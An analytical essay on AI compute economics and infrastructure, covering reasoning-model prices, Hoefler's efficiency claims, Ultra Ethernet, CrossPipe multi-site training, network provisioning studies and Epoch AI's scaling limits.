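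| August 2024 | GPT-4o-mini, $0.60 | GPT-4o, $15 |
| December 2024 | GPT-4o, $10 | o1, $60 |

The price fell from $60 to $0.60 in 32 months, or about 5.6-fold a year. Hoefler labels the first model GPT-3.5, but Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, identifies the $60 model as GPT-3. The later figures appear to be output prices, because Du lists input prices of $0.15 for GPT-4o-mini and $15 for o1.

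With o1, the top price returned to $60 per million tokens, and the cost per answer rose even more than the price per token. If GPT-4o answers a question in 500 tokens and o1 in 10,000, the answers cost half a cent and 60 cents. The o1 answer costs 120 times as much because it uses 20 times as many tokens, each at six times the price.

Hoefler says o3 cost more than $5,000 per task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at about $3,000 per task for o3's high-compute setting on ARC-AGI, a test of generalising from very few examples. At o1's price, $3,000 buys 50 million tokens, far too many for a single chain of reasoning, so OpenAI probably ran many attempts at each task.

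Prices like these don't show what reasoning has to cost. Du calculates that reasoning models were on average 31.5 times as expensive per token as others, but the quarterly figures range from 83 times the price of other models to about half. The low came in early 2025, when DeepSeek offered R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, 96% below o1. Du concludes that the premium reflects market power rather than cost. That goes a little far, since the two models may differ in size, but a company running thousands of hidden inferences per step could hardly charge as little as DeepSeek did.

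### The thousandfold claim

Before he turns to reasoning, Hoefler promises to show how to cut costs by a factor of 1,000, and after the slides on compression and networks he puts the total at more than that. The abstract describes optimisations that have already achieved the thousandfold reduction and brought language models to portable devices. The announcement of the Abu Dhabi talk, ADIA Lab's *From Large Language Models to Reasoning Language Models* (2025), repeats this. ACM was more cautious when it gave Hoefler its prize. insideHPC's *Torsten Hoefler Wins ACM Prize in Computing* quotes ACM as crediting the work of Hoefler and his collaborators with cumulatively speeding up AI workloads by 10 to 1,000 times.

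Hoefler's slides give a factor of 100 for compressing models and 10 to 15 for cheaper bandwidth, which multiply to 1,000 to 1,500, though he doesn't write out the calculation. The factor of 100 is too high because it ignores the storage overhead of sparsity. Even if both factors were right, they would multiply only if they reduced the same expense.

Suppose the network makes up 20% of a system's cost and becomes ten times cheaper. The new total is

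0.80 + 0.20/10 = 0.82

of the old one, a saving of 18%. A free network would save only 20%. The true share varies with the design. If the network were half of the cost, the saving would be 45%. The research group Epoch AI estimates, in *The finances of AI*, that servers account for 60% of the cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Everything outside the servers, including that part of the network, has to fit into the other 40%.

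Hoefler partly answers this by noting that compression makes data movement more important, especially in the network. If compression makes everything except the network 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls to 0.8/100 + 0.2 = 0.208, and the network accounts for 96% of what remains. Making the network ten times cheaper is then worthwhile and lowers the total to 0.028, but the overall gain is only 36-fold. If compression also made the network 100 times cheaper by reducing traffic, adding the tenfold bandwidth improvement would bring the overall gain to 122-fold.

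The two factors also apply mainly to different jobs. Compression mostly makes a finished model cheaper to run, while HammingMesh provides cheaper bandwidth for allreduce, a training operation. When GPTQ compresses a large model to fit on a single GPU, running it requires no network between accelerators.

Training has also become cheaper for other reasons. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. It attributes this to better software in general, a much broader category than Hoefler's methods.

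Observed prices are the best evidence in Hoefler's defense. Roodman and Bye's work for Epoch AI, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science with an o3 model cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did equally well for $0.0004 per question. At 13-fold a year, costs fall a thousandfold in 2.7 years, so cuts of the size Hoefler describes do happen.

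Other measures show slower price declines. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score fell 5 to 10 times a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token at constant quality fell by only about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, and not at all in the last six months. At that average rate, a thousandfold cut would take more than 13 years. The estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach a score, whereas Zhu tracks the whole range of models on sale. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest suitable model saves much more than one who stays with a familiar model.

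None of these studies isolates the effect of quantization, pruning or network design. Gundlach and colleagues try to separate technical progress from competition by looking at openly available models, which should carry small profit margins because any company can offer them. After they also remove the fall in hardware prices, a factor of about 3 a year remains. That factor includes the effects of better training data, smaller models that learn from larger ones, and models divided into experts. As an example of the savings from dividing a model into experts, Du cites a DeepSeek model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computation 18-fold.

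Competition also plays a part. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until rivals catch up.

### Efficiency and total demand

Hoefler doesn't expect cheaper computation to reduce the total amount used. One of his Paris slides includes the line "Reducing Cost Remains Imperative to Continue Scaling", and in the abstract he writes that reasoning models "exponentially increase computational demands". On the price slide he calls for cheaper compute as growth moves from pre-training to inference.

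So far, spending has grown as he expected. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Another estimate from the same month, based on chip sales, is that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which Hoefler had long considered the bottleneck.

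Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best models on benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. Zhu's data do not establish that the quality-adjusted price per completed task fell, but they are a weak test because the token counts come from a single measurement in summer 2026 and cover few of the most cost-efficient models.

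The economist William Stanley Jevons described the same pattern in 1865, when more efficient engines led to more coal use. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) applies this to reasoning models and argues that their demand for compute has no natural saturation point as long as more compute gives better results. That may be true of how much compute people want, but how much they buy also depends on price.

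Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, e. Suppose a better algorithm reduces both the computation and the price per answer to a tenth. With constant elasticity, the number of answers rises by a factor of 10^e, and total computation changes by a factor of 10^(e − 1). Total computation therefore increases by 58% if e is 1.2 and falls by 68% if e is 0.5.

Both values come from studies of cloud computing cited in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026), the higher from Amazon's early service in 2013 and the lower from more recent work. The paper found no estimate for the matrix arithmetic of AI. Unlike a better algorithm, a cheaper chip or network lowers the price of each operation without reducing the number of operations per answer, so any additional use adds to total computation, whatever the elasticity. The growth in 2026 doesn't establish the elasticity for AI,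 because models also improved and customers would probably have bought more of a better model even at the same price.

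## Networks and energy as limits on training, 2025 to 2026

If demand for computation keeps growing, developers must connect more accelerators and find the electricity to run them. Hoefler's recent work is mostly about the connections. He has helped develop Ultra Ethernet, a standard aimed mainly at the network that joins accelerators inside a data centre, and CrossPipe, a method for training one model in several data centres at once.

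### Ultra Ethernet

AI clusters built on Ethernet have generally used RoCE, a protocol that lets one machine write directly into another's memory. RoCE took its rules from InfiniBand, a specialised network designed more than 25 years ago, when computation was expensive. In *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025) estimate that the cost of a transistor has since fallen more than 100,000-fold, while usable bandwidth has grown 100-fold. Designers can therefore use about 1,000 times as much computation for each bit they move, and Ultra Ethernet uses the extra computation to relax RoCE's rules.

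RoCE requires packets to arrive in order, so the network sends a whole transfer along one path. Switches choose the path by applying a fixed formula to the packet header. Two large transfers can land on the same path and run at half speed until they finish, while other paths stay empty. With 16 equal paths between two machines, two transfers assigned at random share a path 6.25% of the time. In Ultra Ethernet, the sender can vary a number in the header from packet to packet, which spreads a single transfer over many paths. Packets still collide, but only briefly, and the switches' buffers can absorb the excess.

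Sprayed packets arrive out of order, so each one carries the full memory address for its data. The receiving network card can then write the data to the right place immediately and mark the packet as received.

RoCE also needs a network that never drops packets. When a switch's buffer fills up, the switch makes its neighbour pause, which also delays traffic bound for uncongested destinations and can spread the congestion. If a packet is lost, the sender resends it and everything after it. Ultra Ethernet allows a full switch to drop packets, and the sender resends only the missing ones. With an optional feature called trimming, the switch cuts off a packet's data and forwards the header, so the receiver can request the packet again without waiting for a timeout.

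Both the sender and the receiver can control congestion. The sender measures the round-trip time and checks a warning bit that busy switches set in passing packets. It slows down sharply if the bit is set and the round trip is long, and speeds up if neither is the case. The receiver can also hand out sending credits. This works well when four machines send to one, because the receiver can count them and give each 25% of its capacity. But the receiver has no information about a sender's other transfers. If one of two senders is also busy with three other transfers, the receiver still offers each sender 50%, the busy one uses only 25%, and a quarter of the receiver's capacity is wasted. The sender's method would eventually find the spare capacity, so the standard recommends keeping it on when receivers use credits.

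Hoefler's slides for *Ultra Ethernet for Next-Generation AI and HPC Workloads* (2025) list two more faults in RoCE, which uses kilobytes of a network card's memory for every machine it communicates with and leaves security to other software. Ultra Ethernet sets up the necessary records when the first packet arrives, discards them afterwards, and has optional built-in encryption.

As co-chair of the transport working group, Hoefler helped lead work on the layer that contains most of these changes. He is also first author of the paper explaining the standard, written with engineers from network equipment vendors and from Microsoft and OpenAI, which buy the equipment. The group designed and tested the congestion control in simulation, mainly on fat trees. It did not test HammingMesh, so nobody in the consortium has yet shown that Hoefler's protocol works well with his cheaper topology.

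The Ultra Ethernet Consortium released version 1.0 of its standard in 2025 and has since released version 1.1. Its website features an 800-gigabit network card from Broadcom, a member. The SONiC Foundation's open-source switch software has supported trimming since its 2025.11 release. Adoption should be fairly easy, because the standard requires only common features from switches. By late 2026 the standard had reached products, but a network card and a software feature are weak evidence that large training clusters run the full protocol.

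### Training across several sites

A single site may not have enough electricity for a large cluster. Nearly all the power a site uses becomes heat that it must remove, so its cooling must grow with its power supply. *AI Factories and Gigawatt Datacenters* (ISC, 2026), a panel description for a June 2026 supercomputing conference, calls power availability the primary constraint on gigawatt data centres. Microsoft's Fairwater design uses 450 megawatts per site. Microsoft is building several of these sites and intends to train models across them, according to Lockwood's *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026).

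In *CrossPipe* (2025), Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, including Hoefler, look for the best way to divide such a run between sites. Splitting individual layers or experts between sites would require communication at every layer, so they keep that traffic within each site. That leaves data parallelism, in which the sites exchange gradients for every parameter, and pipeline parallelism, in which they exchange only intermediate results. For the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, data parallelism moves about 24 times as much data as pipeline parallelism.

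In simulations of that model, the pipeline was up to 3.05 times as fast as data parallelism when the link carried 4 gigabytes a second. At 64 gigabytes a second, the pipeline was 1.3 times slower than training at one site. Delays of 4 to 128 milliseconds had little effect because each pipeline stage takes about 109 milliseconds to run a forward pass.

Smaller models have less computation to run while messages travel between sites, so the order of work becomes important. Ordinary schedules are designed for messages that arrive almost instantly. In one common schedule, each stage alternates between a forward pass for one group of examples and a backward pass for another. The longest chain of dependent steps can then cross between sites many times, and each crossing adds a delay.

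CrossPipe measures computation and communication times and rearranges the work to suit them. It also splits each backward pass into two parts. The first computes the gradient that the previous stage depends on, so CrossPipe usually runs it early. The second computes the gradient for the stage's own weights, which no other stage needs, so it can run later, when the stage would otherwise be idle.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 32 accelerators in one supercomputer, using software to imitate the links between sites. CrossPipe shortened training steps by up to 33.6% compared with ordinary schedules, or up to 21.9% when those schedules also used its improved message handling. With the longest delays tested, it took 0.196 seconds per group of examples, against 0.309 for the best ordinary schedule. Doubling both the batch and the memory for intermediate results reduced CrossPipe's time to 0.145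 seconds, still above the 0.118 seconds recorded without any delay. Training across sites is therefore still slower than training at one site, and nobody has yet measured the slowdown with CrossPipe in real data centres at full scale.

### The electricity for one run

A simple example shows what slower training means for energy. Assume a run of 10^26 FLOP, about 300 times GPT-3's, on 100,000 accelerators with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second each. At 40% utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real run achieves, the time is

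10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If we also assume that each accelerator accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the cluster draws 140 megawatts and the run uses 97 gigawatt-hours. If utilisation falls to 30% at the same power, the run takes 39 days and uses 130 gigawatt-hours, a third more. Real accelerators use somewhat less power while they wait for data, so the increase in energy would be smaller.

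Raising utilisation can save more electricity at an efficient site than improving cooling can. EPFL's *Beyond AI Energy Wall* reports that the largest cloud companies use about 1.2 times as much electricity as their computing equipment alone. Eliminating all of this overhead would save 17%, while raising utilisation from 30% to 40% would save 25%.

Splitting the example between two sites lowers the demand on each to 70 megawatts but doesn't reduce the total. If the link between the sites slowed training by a factor of 1.3, as in the Llama simulation, the run would use up to 126 gigawatt-hours. Multi-site training thus lets a developer use more power than one site can supply, but it uses more energy overall.

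Hoefler has said little about electricity. In a March 2025 interview (Russo, 2025), he called needlessly precise numbers wasteful and credited 4-bit and 8-bit storage of some parameters with making training ten times as fast. He mentioned the tens of billions of dollars that countries and companies are investing, but not the power their machines use. The programme notes for insideHPC's podcast *Torsten Hoefler on the Present and Future of HPC-AI* (2024) list data-centre power and cooling among the topics. CrossPipe lists lower energy consumption among its aims, but its experiments measure only time, so the link between his methods and energy has to be inferred from utilisation, as in the example above.

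### How much network a training run needs

In November 2026, *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari et al., 2026) provided a more direct test of Hoefler's claim that communication is the main bottleneck. Hoefler co-wrote the study with researchers then at Microsoft. They recorded real AI workloads and calculated how they would run on faster or slower networks. The largest workload was a training run of Grok-1, xAI's mixture-of-experts model with 314 billion parameters, on 4,096 GPUs. Another was a training run of Llama 70B on 128 GPUs.

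Each recording shows which computations and messages had to wait for which others. The team gave every message a delay L plus a transfer time proportional to its size, then calculated the earliest possible finish. For changes in L, the result has the form

T(L) = max over all chains k of (C_k + λ_k · L)

where a chain is a sequence of dependent steps, λ_k is the number of messages between servers in it, and C_k is the rest of its duration. The chain that takes longest determines the running time. If it contains 1,000 messages, one extra microsecond of delay lengthens the step by a millisecond.

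A single calculation for the Grok run would have needed an estimated 34 terabytes of memory. Bonato and colleagues avoided this by analysing each type of group communication once and reusing the result. In a smaller Llama run, each GPU performed 202 of these operations, which were of only 15 types. Their predictions for Grok were off by about 9% on average at the sizes they could check fully.

The two training runs responded very differently to bandwidth. For Llama, raising bandwidth from 100 to 200 gigabits a second per link roughly halved the time of a step. Raising it from 800 to 1,600 nearly doubled the cost of the network and saved only a small fraction of the time. Bonato and colleagues cite 20% as the network's share of the total cost of training frontier models. At that share, doubling the network's price pays off only if steps become at least 17% shorter. Below 200 gigabits, Llama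 slowed down rapidly. The paper reports a nearly thirtyfold slowdown at 20 gigabits, but in this model a tenfold cut from the machine's own 200 gigabits can cause at most a tenfold slowdown, so that figure probably uses a faster baseline.

Bandwidth had almost no effect on Grok's running time, which depended mostly on computation. This conflicts with Hoefler's 2025 slides, which place AI training as a whole among the workloads most sensitive to bandwidth. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because the two runs differed in model, cluster size and hardware. Grok ran on newer machines with 800-gigabit links, in racks that connect 72 GPUs directly.

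Delays of 1 to 50 microseconds, the range of good data-centre networks, had little effect on either run. Longer delays mattered more because they add up along a chain of messages, and Grok's longest chain contained about 22,500. Raising the delay from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond increased Grok's predicted step time from about 11 to 31 seconds. A signal takes roughly a millisecond to travel 200 kilometres through fibre, so training across distant sites would be very slow if every server had to communicate at that distance. CrossPipe avoids most of this problem by sending only pipeline traffic over the long link.

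All these results are lower bounds on running time. They leave out congestion and lost packets, the problems Ultra Ethernet is meant to solve, so a real network may need more capacity than the study suggests. They also assume a fixed GPU speed, and faster GPUs would spend a larger share of their time waiting for data. The study weakens the claim that AI needs the fastest possible network, but it supports Hoefler's case for measuring what a workload needs before buying a network.

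### Epoch AI's limit at 2 × 10^28 FLOP

Even if present networks are adequate, much larger runs could outgrow them. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, published in 2024, estimates that runs above 2 × 10^28 FLOP cannot use their hardware efficiently. The analysis assumes the technology of the time, a dense model with 20 tokens per parameter, and at most three months of training. To finish on time, a larger run has to divide its matrices among more GPUs. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ operations but only 3d² memory reads and writes, so smaller pieces involve less arithmetic for each number moved, and eventually the arithmetic units have to wait for data.

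A developer can pay for more GPUs and accept lower utilisation, up to a second limit that Epoch AI calls the latency wall. Each training step must pass through all the layers in both directions, with some communication delay at each layer. For N parameters, a batch of B tokens and a training time t, the condition is

N ≤ t · B / (80 × layers × delay)

For a three-month training run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the parameter count N can be at most about 400 trillion, or 2 × 10^31 FLOP of training compute. Adding GPUs doesn't raise this limit, because the steps have to run one after another.

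This strongly supports Hoefler's view that data movement will eventually limit scaling. His 2025 slides similarly distinguish bandwidth, which is a matter of cost, from latency, which the speed of light makes hard to improve. But Epoch AI is pessimistic about his kind of solution. Raising the first limit even tenfold through hardware would require faster memory, more network bandwidth and lower latency together, and a cheaper topology provides only one of the three. Epoch AI considers larger batches more promising, since they allow fewer steps with more work in each. If batches can grow as fast as one 2024 study suggests, the efficient range extends to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

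Several of these assumptions are now out of date. The 72-GPU racks and 800-gigabit links in the Grok study should raise the first limit, though it is unclear by how much. Developers also now train smaller models on far more text, which lowers the compute at which training reaches the latency wall. The wall limits the number of steps and therefore the number of tokens, to about 7 × 10^15 with the figures above. A model trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, like the 8-billion-parameter one discussed earlier, reaches that number with a 94th of the compute, or about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The actual reduction should be smaller, because smaller models have fewer layers and longer runs may tolerate larger batches.

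Epoch AI expected developers to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP in around three years. By its own figures, the largest known run had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, so it would take closer to four years.

Power may become a problem sooner than data movement. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months would need about 6.4 million of the accelerators from the energy example and 9 gigawatts, as much power as 20 Fairwater sites. Chips would have to be many times more efficient for the run to fit into one site. Text is another obstacle, because a model trained at that scale would need about 300 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as the 8-billion-parameter model used.

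### Lockwood's case against giant clusters

Glenn Lockwood, who supported the training of a very large model at Microsoft before moving to the data company VAST, thinks developers no longer need to approach these limits. His main example is a model, evidently GPT-4.5, that OpenAI released in February 2025 and shut down that July. It was extremely hard to train, cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, and disappointed users. OpenAI's first reasoning model had a much better reception. Lockwood infers that OpenAI trained it on a smaller, older cluster, based on its release date and the lack of a second giant machine. He thinks companies are still building enormous clusters mostly because of sunk costs, since they planned the clusters years earlier.

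Lockwood also looked at about two dozen recent production runs and found that developers seemed to prefer training moderately sized models for hours or days over training huge ones for months. Short runs are easier to staff, and developers can discover a failed design before wasting weeks on it. He concludes that networks need to grow less in the near future and that new transport protocols are less urgent. This conclusion directly challenges Ultra Ethernet, which Hoefler and colleagues designed for millions of endpoints because they expect AI systems to need that many.

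The evidence is suggestive but limited. Lockwood describes his argument as part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial. One disappointing model doesn't prove that larger models have stopped improving, and its price may not reflect its cost.

Shortening a run by adding GPUs can also require more network bandwidth. Lockwood notes that a month of training on 10,000 GPUs could take three days on 100,000. With data parallelism and the same batch size, each GPU would do a tenth of the computation per step but exchange nearly as much gradient data, so it would need about ten times the bandwidth to keep communication at the same share of the time. Larger batches would avoid this, but only until they stop improving the model efficiently.

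Like Lockwood, Hoefler sees reasoning as a way forward, and companies can spread the extra inference it requires over many separate clusters. Bonato and colleagues found that bandwidth hardly affected inference in their test, which supports Lockwood's view. But they tested an 8-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, and a service that distributes a large model's experts over many servers must move far more data between them.
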